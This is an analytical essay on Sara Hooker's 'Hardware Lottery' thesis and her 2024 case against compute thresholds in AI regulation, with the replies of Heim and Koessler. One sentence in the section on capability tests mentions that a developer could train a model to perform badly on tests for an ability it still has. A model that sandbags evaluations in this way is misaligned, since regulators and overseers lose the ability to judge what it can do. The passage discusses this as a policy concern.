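# Sara Hooker on hardware, scale and compute thresholds: from "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) to the 2024 critique and its replies

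## The 2020 essay: how hardware helps decide which research ideas win

Sara Hooker is a machine-learning researcher who writes about the role of computing power in artificial intelligence. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), written at Google Brain, a Google AI research group at the time, Hooker argued that the chips and programming tools of the day help determine which research ideas succeed. Hooker later headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company Cohere, and in 2024 published a second essay arguing against laws that single out AI models by the amount of computation that went into them. Hooker has since co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up that has raised $50 million for what Kahn (2026) describes as a bet on smaller, smarter models in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*.

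Both essays assume some vocabulary. A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding large tables of adjustable numbers. These numbers are its parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters, over and over, to reduce its errors. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step such as an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For language models a common approximation is

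C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's prediction error and its training compute, size and data. In its simplest form, the error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% requires another tenfold increase.

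### How neural networks lost, and then won

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not a rival idea was better. The essay begins by observing that machine-learning researchers mostly ignore hardware, although their results depend on it. Hooker traces this habit to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. While it held, general-purpose processors improved so fast (roughly a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010) that a company designing a specialised chip could expect the next general-purpose one to overtake it. A new chip also typically costs $30-80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Chip makers therefore had good reason to avoid experiments. Researchers who wrote algorithms had no means of influencing them and came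 to treat hardware as something to work around. Chip makers, algorithm researchers and the people who wrote the software in between grew apart.

Hooker's earliest example of hardware holding back an idea is Charles Babbage's programmable computer. Babbage designed it in 1837 but had difficulty making parts precisely enough to build it. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas a century later, when they had the electronics to try them.

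Neural networks are the essay's central example. Researchers had backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter, by the 1960s, and by 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters. Hooker writes that the field took three decades to widely accept deep networks, those with many layers, and she blames the delay largely on the ordinary processor, or CPU. A CPU can carry out almost any set of instructions, but it works through them more or less in sequence and fetches its data through a single channel to memory. Neural networks mostly need matrix multiplication, which consists of many small calculations that could run at once. On a CPU, moving data to and from memory became the limit, and training a network with many layers was impractical. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most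 of these suited logic programming, and the few designed for neural networks lacked a consumer market to pay for them. Graphics chips, or GPUs, which were developed for video games, perform many simple operations in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them.

The essay misstates the hardware used in one of its examples. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network in which some units learned to respond to objects such as cats. Hooker writes that a paper published a year later solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. In that paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues used three machines, each with two quad-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. The essay's figures appear to describe one machine and count its processors as cores. The reduction from Google's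 1,000 machines to three is still very large.

A less noticed detail of that work arguably supports Hooker's thesis better. The first GPU code that Coates and colleagues wrote ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They sped it up by changing the network to suit the chip. They made groups of neurons share the same patch of the image, so that the calculation broke down into dense matrix multiplications, and their main routines then reached 700 to 890 billion operations per second.

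Hooker extends the argument to software. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI research was symbolic, with programmers writing knowledge down as facts and if-then rules. LISP and Prolog, the field's favoured languages until the mid-1990s, handled logical expressions well but made neural networks cumbersome to write. In the first version of the essay Hooker remarked that symbolic approaches had "yet to bear fruit", a line the revised version drops. The remark points to a limit of the thesis, because symbolic AI had suitable tools for decades and still lost its lead. Hooker allows for this by holding that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once and fails if any one is missing. On that view compatible hardware is necessary for an idea to win, but not sufficient.

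### Specialised chips and the case of capsule networks

"The Hardware Lottery" warns that the end of Moore's law is making mainstream research cheaper and unusual ideas relatively more expensive to try. Chip designers can no longer count on automatic gains in speed, so they build more specialised chips. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), for instance, is designed for the matrix multiplications that neural networks use. A design pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, which pushes designers towards models that already have commercial customers.

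Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, or vector, instead of the single number that an ordinary artificial neuron outputs. The vector's length represents the probability that some part of an object is in the picture, and its direction represents the part's position, size or orientation. A routing procedure then compares the outputs of lower capsules and strengthens their links to the higher capsules they agree on. The design was meant to help a network learn how parts make up wholes, and so recognise an object from a new angle.

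Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Programming frameworks get their speed on these chips from a small set of kernels, routines that engineers have tuned by hand for standard operations. A researcher with a non-standard operation can ask a compiler to generate a new kernel, but the results were erratic. Even for a conventional convolution, one search ran for an hour and produced code that was eight times too slow. The researcher can also build the operation from existing kernels. This was the easiest and fastest solution for capsules, though it meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

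Hooker attributes the poor performance to chips over-optimised for matrix multiplication, while Barham and Isard blame much of it on the software layered on top of the chips. Their explanation is more hopeful, because a better compiler costs far less than a new chip.

It is also doubtful that capsule networks deserved to win. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 versions and found no sign of the hierarchy of parts that was supposed to be their advantage. Each capsule routed its output to much the same place whatever the image. Many capsules also became inactive, because the signal that adjusts parameters during training faded before reaching them. In one set of models with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer remained active. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) also reports "dead" capsules in experiments on five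 image datasets. The best capsule design reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, when the leading conventional networks exceeded 90%.

Faster chips would not have fixed these faults, although easier experiments might have exposed them sooner. Hooker asked readers to accept that capsules were hard to test, whether or not they believed in the idea. But the case shows only that an unusual idea was hard to test, not that a better idea lost because of hardware.

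In the essay, Hooker complained that there was no easy way to measure what researchers lose by leaving the mainstream. Three years later she helped produce an estimate in *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023). The team took 63 to 65 functions from each of three popular machine-learning libraries, the 20 most common and a random sample of the rest, and ran the libraries' own tests on a GPU and a TPU. Of the PyTorch functions, 44% failed partly or completely on the TPU. Of those that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. PyTorch's 20 most common functions failed about as often as the others. JAX, a library that Google developed with TPUs in mind, had failure rates of only 3% on the TPU and 2% on the GPU.

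These tests cover single functions in software versions that are now old, and they measure how hard it is to switch chips, not whether a research idea succeeds. They still give a sense of how large the obstacle can be, and the JAX result suggests that careful software design can remove much of it.

Hooker's 2020 essay proposes ways to make new combinations of hardware, software and algorithms cheaper to explore. She discusses chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, although programming them is slow and painful. She also calls for sustained public and private funding of designs without an immediate market, such as optical or brain-inspired computing. She mentions a $1.5 billion American programme and a $47 billion Chinese fund, but warns that even these sums may fall short because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to arrive. As a nearer-term goal,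 she recommends improving software through specialised languages that work across different chips, programs that tune themselves to the chip they run on, and better tools for showing researchers how hardware affects their results.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson" and the missing counterfactual

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, which is the main difficulty with the thesis. The same history supports another reading. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods which use ever more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He gives chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In each, researchers first tried to encode what experts know, but large-scale search or learning eventually overtook that approach.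 Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation.

Sutton and Hooker both hold that neural networks needed far more computation than early researchers had. But Sutton treats computation as a single commodity that gets cheaper for everyone, while Hooker argues that it comes in different kinds, and that decades of cheaper CPUs did little for an algorithm that needed parallel arithmetic. Hooker seems to explain better why neural networks succeeded when they did. On the final outcome, the evidence leans towards Sutton, because neural networks prevailed despite decades of unsuitable hardware. In the best-documented case, then, the hardware lottery delayed a good idea but didn't stop it. However, an idea that hardware did stop would be hard to find in the record, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Hooker.

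Recent work has not settled the matter. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) presents a simple economic model of AI research as a way to quantify the view that Moore's law has been the main driver of progress, though it also stresses the supply of skilled researchers. This is close to Sutton's position, but the model covers the field's total output, so it cannot show which designs benefited. Most of the current argument is about the transformer, which consists largely of matrix multiplications and is the architecture behind today's large language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, but grants that a hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on what already works. The most defensible view is probably that of *The Giant Hippocampus*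 (2026), which holds that hardware made transformers cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, but that this does not prove any alternative was superior.

The transformer may also have lasted because most proposed improvements do not work, which would be true without any hardware lottery. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) compared 20 modifications in models of one to three billion parameters and found that most did not carry over. The researchers also retrained their unmodified model on a second type of chip to check that their results were not specific to the first. However, all 20 modifications were variations on a design that already suits GPUs. A direct test of Hooker's thesis would compare rival architectures at equal cost, each with hardware and software tuned to it, which would be extremely expensive.

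### The essay's doubts about scale

By 2020 several large laboratories were betting that neural networks would keep improving with more parameters and data. Hooker questioned whether this was sustainable. The essay compares two of Google's image-recognition networks. From Inception V3 to Inception V4, the number of parameters rose from 21.8 to 41.1 million, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.8% to 80.0%. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) confirms these figures. Hooker added that training the language model GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million or more, whereas the human brain runs on about as much energy as an electric shaver. She compared the whole effort to building "a ladder to the moon".

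Diminishing returns of this kind are weak evidence that scaling will fail, because a scaling law predicts them. Each further gain costs a multiple of the last, and progress continues as long as someone is willing to pay. Mitterreiter and colleagues note that by 2022 the best transformer-based network had reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet. Its error rate of about 9% was less than half of Inception V4's 20%. Language models have advanced much further. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, trained with far more compute than GPT-3, and their developers have spent far more than $12 million. Read as a warning that returns would soon stop justifying the cost, the passage has not proved accurate.

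Hooker's narrower point, that adding parameters is an unreliable way to improve ability, has held up better. Coates and colleagues had already seen this in 2013, when their network of 11 billion parameters recognised faces slightly less well than one of 1.8 billion (86.5% against 88.2%). The later gains on ImageNet also came partly from new designs and more data, not just size. Hooker returned to this loose connection between scale and ability in a later essay on scaling, and in 2024 she based an argument about law on it.

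## The 2024 essay: Hooker's case against compute thresholds

By July 2024 the United States and the European Union had adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The American threshold came from Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023 and no longer in force. The text in the Federal Register (2023) covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, the figure was 10²³. Developers above these levels had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The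 EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the Act's category of models with systemic risk.

Performing 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which were commonly used for training in the early 2020s, about a year at full speed. Each A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, according to *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on an open language model of that name. The BLOOM team reached about half that speed in its fastest configuration, and at that rate the 10,000 chips would need about two years.

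Hooker then headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's policy primer based on the essay, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), came out the same month. The company therefore had a stake in the outcome, though it is not obvious which policy would have favored it. Command R, one of its models at the time, had 35 billion parameters, and a high compute threshold would probably have exempted a model of that size while covering competitors' larger ones. Hooker also asked supporters of thresholds for criticism, and the essay thanks several of them for their comments, including Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung.

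### Small models that beat large ones

Compute thresholds rely on the assumptions that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Most of Hooker's essay concerns the first assumption. She accepts that scale has been the most dependable way to improve performance. But she argues that recent progress owes as much to better methods, and that a law based only on training compute will miss models that became capable by other means.

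One such means is better data. If developers remove duplicates and poor-quality text, a model can learn as much from a smaller training set, with less compute. Another is post-training, which follows the main training run. Developers teach a model to follow instructions, or to prefer answers that people rate highly, using a small fraction of the compute used in the main run. They can also have a large model write training examples for a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

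Architecture also affects how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Convolutional networks and transformers each changed this, and Hooker expects another such change because today's networks learn so inefficiently. Standard training shows a network every example equally often and minimises its average error. The network learns common patterns early, and much of the benefit of making it larger comes from learning rare ones. A design that learned rare patterns with less compute would make any threshold based on transformers outdated.

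Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models by their scores on standard tests. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Over the same period, more and more larger models scored below the best small one. Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, which she writes is "easily outperformed" by Meta's Llama-3 8B, and BLOOM 176B, which loses to Cohere's Aya 23 8B, a model with 4.5% as many parameters. (The number in each name is the parameter count in billions.)

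However, the leaderboard comparison sorts models by parameters, while the laws sort them by compute. A small model can take more compute to train than a large one if it is trained on much more text. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so we can use reported token counts to check how much this matters. Meta reports more than 15 trillion training tokens for its Llama-3 models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) gives 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and the *BLOOM* paper gives 366 billion.

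| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Llama-3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |

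The estimate for Falcon agrees with its developers' own figure of 43,500 petaflop-days, which also comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but appears to have used only about half the compute. The hardware records are consistent with this, since BLOOM took 1.08 million hours on A100 chips and Llama-3 8B took 1.3 million hours on the faster H100. Hooker compared BLOOM with Aya 23 8B, not with Llama-3, but Aya may also have used more compute than BLOOM. Any model with 8 billion parameters does so once it is trained on more than about 8 trillion tokens. BLOOM's poor showing is therefore good evidence that size is a bad guide to ability, but not that compute is.

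The Falcon example does support Hooker. Falcon 180B used about five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B, which Meta released within six months of the Falcon paper. Hooker says Falcon is the weaker model, although she gives no scores for the pair. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put the weaker model first.

Meta's test results allow a cleaner comparison because one team ran all the tests. Llama 2 70B and Llama-3 8B used almost the same compute, despite a ninefold difference in size. Before post-training, Llama 2 70B was ahead on 10 of 11 tests, mostly by modest margins. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 69.7% against 66.6%. Among the versions tuned to follow instructions, Llama-3 8B scored higher on all five tests, and on a set of programming problems it scored 62.2% against 25.6%. The two models, trained with nearly equal compute, thus had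 roughly equal general ability before post-training but differed widely after it. Post-training probably explains much of that difference, as Hooker would predict, though the two models also learned from different text.

Within a single generation, compute was a much better guide to performance. Llama-3 70B used almost nine times the compute of Llama-3 8B and beat it on all 16 tests. The evidence therefore suggests that compute ranks models of the same date and family fairly well, but becomes unreliable when training methods change. That is a serious problem for a fixed legal threshold, which has to apply to models of many dates. It is still a weaker conclusion than Hooker's suggestion that compute is ceasing to predict performance at all. All five models also fall below both general thresholds, so none of these comparisons shows a model below a threshold outperforming one above it.

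### From compute to danger

To choose a threshold on scientific grounds, a government would need to know the amount of compute at which a particular danger appears. Hooker argues that nobody can predict this. Scaling laws forecast a model's prediction error, not whether it can write working malware or help someone culture a virus. Some abilities improve smoothly with scale, but others improve erratically or seem to appear suddenly.

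Scaling curves are also based on little data. Each data point is a trained model, which is expensive, so researchers often fit a curve to fewer than 100 of them. A legislator who wants a number that will last for years has to extrapolate much further from such a curve than a company planning its next model, and the forecasts are worst at that distance. Hooker notes an exception in code generation, which has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. It may therefore be possible to forecast some specific risks if governments say which ones they care about.

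Even a perfect forecast of a model's ability would not show how dangerous the model is. Hooker imagines two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. Both would fall on the same side of a compute threshold. Cohere adds that a model trained on toxic or sensitive data can cause harm even at low levels of ability, and that the same model poses different risks when it searches a historical archive and when it summarises patients' clinical notes. The primer likens a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without checking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a live wire.

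This is true, but the threshold was never meant to measure the risk of each use. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, as Cohere acknowledges. The objection counts against treating compute as a full measure of risk, but much less against using it to decide which models to examine.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Hooker grants that FLOP have advantages as a legal measure. The count stays the same whatever chips a developer uses, which matters given her 2020 argument that hardware was growing more varied and harder to compare. Cloud companies could also estimate it from their own records. But she lists several gaps in what the laws count.

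Inference compute is the most important. It consists of the operations a model performs when someone uses it, which add nothing to the training total. A user can have a model work through a problem in steps, or generate many answers and keep the best. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques yield gains of 5 to 20 times over a model's base performance. Giving a model a search tool or a longer input also requires little or no extra training. By 2024 Google's Gemini could take in about two million tokens at once, enough for several books. Hooker points out that someone could include sensitive biological data in the input to a model that wasn't trained on it.

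Distillation creates a related gap, because the small model benefits from the large model's training, but the small model's compute total does not include that training.

It is also unclear who should count the compute when several developers work on a model. One company may release a model, a second may teach it to follow instructions, and a third may adapt it again. The AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used in training, but the last developer may not know how much the earlier ones used. The problem is worse when many participants train a model together on scattered machines.

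Some designs make it unclear which operations to count. A mixture of experts is a network divided into many sub-networks, called experts, with each piece of text passing through only a few. Hooker asks whether a developer should count every expert or only those active when the model answers, and recommends counting them all. This question seems easy to settle, because a tally of the operations performed in training already includes every expert. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained models, are harder. Each model might fall below a threshold on its own, and the laws did not specify whether to add their totals. The same uncertainty applies to products that pass work from one model to the next, and to agents that use tools.

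Low-precision arithmetic also complicates compute thresholds. To save memory, developers increasingly replace long decimal numbers with shorter ones or with integers. The executive order counted integer and floating-point operations equally, although less precise arithmetic usually reduces performance somewhat. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained with integers might avoid the threshold. Hooker adds that the laws do not specify whether to count the operations a calculation needs in theory or those a chip performs.

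A single compute threshold also affects different kinds of model unequally. Code and biology models generally need less compute than general language models, while models that cover many languages need more, because each language takes up some of the network's capacity. Hooker worries that the threshold would penalise multilingual models, which were a speciality of her group.

The United States did set a separate threshold for biology, and Hooker uses it to show how hard it is to get such a number right. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without, in her view, posing a clearly greater risk than earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the source of that figure, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap finished training the model in June 2023, four months before the order. The model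 therefore already exceeded the threshold when it took effect, whereas Hooker's account implies that technology overtook it later. If the threshold was meant to mark the point where new dangers begin, it was already too low for this model, the largest at the time.

The word "primarily" left a larger loophole. Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, was trained with more than 10²³ operations, partly on protein databases. Most of its training data was not biological, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still count as non-biological. Hooker sees this as an invitation to cheat, since a developer could avoid the lower threshold just by keeping the biological share of the data below half.

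Better drafting could fix most of these problems, and Hooker says so when she calls for a common standard. But no definition of training compute, however careful, will include inference compute, which is used after training ends.

### Did anyone justify the numbers?

Hooker writes that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ "rather than a number smaller or larger". The American order gives no reason for its figure, which it presents as interim. Her claim is slightly too strong for Europe. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as a way to capture the most advanced models, and Cohere's primer quotes the Commission's earlier explanation that the capabilities of models above the line were "not yet well enough understood". These statements explain why the threshold was set near the compute used to train the leading models of the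 day, but they do not show that anything dangerous happens at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the kind of justification Hooker wanted.

She also objected that the thresholds missed almost every model in use. She wrote that no model exceeded the American figure and only a handful would exceed the European one. (Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released that July with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, was among the few, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.) Yet some known harms grow with scale well below these thresholds. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of the rare items in their training data, which can include private information.

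Whether low coverage is a fault depends on the purpose of the law. A rule meant to give early warning of unfamiliar dangers ought to exempt most existing models, and Cohere concedes that the thresholds are sensible for that purpose. Hooker replies that governments should then name the future risks they have in mind, so that the public can judge whether to spend scarce expert staff on them and scientists can check whether compute predicts them.

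### What Hooker proposed instead

Hooker's main proposal is a dynamic threshold. Each year regulators would rank new models and give extra scrutiny to roughly the top 5-10%. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises as incomes do, and to an American limit on consumer credit that is adjusted for inflation. The number of models to examine each year would be predictable, which would help new safety institutes build expertise. Regulators could also rank biology models separately from general ones.

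Her statistical argument for this is less convincing. She writes that fixed thresholds suit quantities such as birth weight because these follow a stable, bell-shaped distribution, whereas training compute is heavily skewed and changes quickly. But the shape of the distribution matters little. A fixed blood-alcohol limit works because a given level of alcohol impairs drivers in much the same way every year, however drinking is distributed across the population. The better argument for a moving threshold is the one from the Falcon comparison, that the ability a model gets from a given amount of compute keeps changing.

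Hooker recommends ranking models by an index of several measures, of which compute could be one. The index would include tests designed for the specific risks a government has named and some measure of general performance, such as people's ratings of open-ended answers. Regulators could revise it as their concerns changed. Where laws continue to count FLOP, she wants a technical standard that covers low-precision arithmetic, mixtures of experts and training in several stages. She also wants governments to collect technical reports from a range of experts before they adopt any threshold. The essay does not give weights for the index or define which releases belong in the ranking, and the number of models in the top 5% depends heavily on that definition.

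Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had made a similar case that April in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, but he put more weight on incentives. Banks want to grow even though some banking rules apply only above a certain size, whereas AI companies try to use less compute because it costs money, even without a law that gives them another reason to. Ball thought a threshold would work badly whether governments raised it or left it alone. If they kept raising it to follow the largest models, it would cover only the biggest companies, which already tested their models extensively, while smaller companies soon reached the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at 10²⁶, falling costs would eventually bring much of the industry under supervision.

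Ball's remedy went further than Hooker's. He wanted governments to stop using compute to trigger regulation of models and rely instead on existing law and voluntary technical standards. But he would have allowed reporting requirements for the models trained with the most compute, and reporting was most of what the American threshold required.

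## The reply: compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of Hooker's evidence but defend the thresholds for a narrower job than the one she criticises. The main statement of this view comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the April article *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) described a threshold as a "trigger" for closer examination of a model. He and Koessler published a longer paper in May, before Hooker posted her essay on 8 July, and answered her by name in their August revision. They granted that she raised "some relevant challenges" but wrote that her essay "lacks nuance".

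Their central idea is to use compute as an initial filter. Regulators can't examine every model closely, so they need a quick, cheap test to pick out the few worth examining. The results of that examination then determine what safety measures the developer has to take.

### A chain of proxies

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect measure of risk. They argue that compute tracks prediction error, error tracks ability, and ability tracks risk, though each link is imperfect. The link from compute to error is the firmest, because scaling laws describe it. The link from error to ability is looser. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal analysis that Heim co-wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped well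 above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which hides steady improvement until the answers are exactly right. Heim and his co-authors reply that all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate, because a nearly correct answer to a sum is still wrong.

The risk an ability creates depends largely on things outside the model. For instance, the ability may help defenders as much as attackers, or society may have learned to cope with it.

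Both sides agree that nobody can say at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Hooker concludes that governments have no scientific basis for choosing a threshold, while Heim and Koessler conclude that governments should look hardest at models built on a scale nobody has tried before, since those are the most likely to contain surprises. On their reasoning, a threshold only has to be near the scale of the largest existing models and doesn't have to correspond to a known danger. This is a good argument for examining the largest models, but it does little to address Hooker's other worry, that better methods will give small models the abilities that made large ones a concern.

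For a fuller account of how compute relates to risk, Heim refers readers to two papers with many authors. Hooker is a co-author of the first, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Heim co-wrote the second, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which concedes that progress in hardware and software "will over time erode the effectiveness of many compute governance mechanisms". Heim and Koessler expected the change to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

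### Compute against its rivals

Heim and Koessler favour compute because it combines six features. It tracks risk, though only through the chain above, and it is easy to measure. It is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute usually gets a worse model, and companies already economise on it wherever they can. Developers have to book chips in advance, so they know the figure before training starts and can protect the model from theft from the beginning. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the data or the design, because cloud companies bill for chip time. Finally, compute tracks cost: a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply.

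A developer might try to hide a large run by splitting it among several cloud companies. Heim replies that each new generation of leading models needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is set just above today's models, the developer would need more than ten suppliers that each had enough chips and didn't become suspicious.

The claim that compute is easy to measure needs some qualification, because different methods can give different results. The EU's Joint Research Centre, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describes both the formula based on parameters and training tokens and a hardware method that multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. For BLOOM, the formula gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while the hardware method gives about 6 × 10²³, using 1.08 million chip-hours at the team's best speed. Heim thinks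 exact accuracy matters little when the leading models grow tenfold at each step. Accuracy would matter to a developer whose model fell close to the threshold, and Heim, like Hooker, wanted clearer guidance on what to count.

The two obvious rivals are capability tests and "effective compute". Capability tests include benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. Effective compute adjusts the raw count for better methods:

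effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference model

If today's methods get the same result with half the compute that the reference model's methods needed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler rated all three measures in their August paper.

| Feature | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
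| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of evasion | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Checkable by outsiders | High | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |

These ratings are the authors' first-pass judgements, not measurements. Compute comes out ahead on every practical feature but behind on correlation with risk, which matters most to a safety law. In April, Heim had rated that correlation higher, at "medium to high".

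The case against relying on capability tests alone is strong. A test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Slightly rewording a question can change the result. A company can choose flattering tests, or train its model to do badly on tests for an ability it still has. Thorough tests are also slow and expensive, and nobody can run them on a model that does not yet exist.

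Effective compute has a different weakness, which is that someone has to choose how to measure a method's gains in efficiency. If they use prediction error, effective compute predicts danger no better than raw compute does, and if they use a benchmark, it has the benchmark's faults. Regulators would also need to know about a company's private methods to check the figure. Heim and Koessler call the idea highly promising but recommend it only for companies' internal use until researchers agree on a standard.

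Compute is useful as a filter mainly because it is convenient. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a filter, which has to work before anyone knows much about the model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* starts from a more sceptical position but reaches a similar conclusion, describing compute as an increasingly unreliable proxy that still has advantages many other approaches lack.

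### Two stages, and how closely the laws follow them

In Heim's proposed design, a model that crosses the compute threshold undergoes capability assessments, and special rules apply if these show a serious risk. All other models, including those below the threshold, remain subject only to the general and sector-specific law that covers all AI. For example, a firm that builds a legal adviser on top of a large model would answer for bad advice under the rules for that use. Heim and Koessler would ideally base the second stage on direct estimates of risk, but they consider the estimation methods too immature to do more than inform decisions.

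Using compute as a first filter answers Hooker's objection that two models with equal compute can differ greatly in danger. The filter selects both for examination, and the examination shows how dangerous each one is.

The American order was close to this design, since it mostly required reports and test results. The AI Act departs from it by requiring developers above the European threshold to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, as well as evaluate their models. These duties apply even if no one has first found the model to be dangerous. How much a developer must do about a risk depends on what it finds, so the Act still leaves room for a second stage. But Hooker's objection to sorting models by compute applies more strongly to the Act than to the filter in Heim's diagram.

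### What the laws already allowed for

Hooker calls the thresholds "hard-coded" and does not discuss the provisions for changing them. Section 4.2(b) of the American order required the Secretary of Commerce to update the figures regularly. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and the Commission has said it could add further thresholds. Heim and Koessler wanted American officials to consider a change at least every couple of months. The Institute for Law & AI's article raises the option of a fixed timetable, citing a study which found that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a set interval for doing so.

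These provisions rebut the charge that the numbers could not move, but Hooker's point still stands that officials would have to keep revisiting them, which would take staff time and lose them some credibility. The dynamic threshold she prefers would change without anyone having to decide. In the European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 10²⁵.

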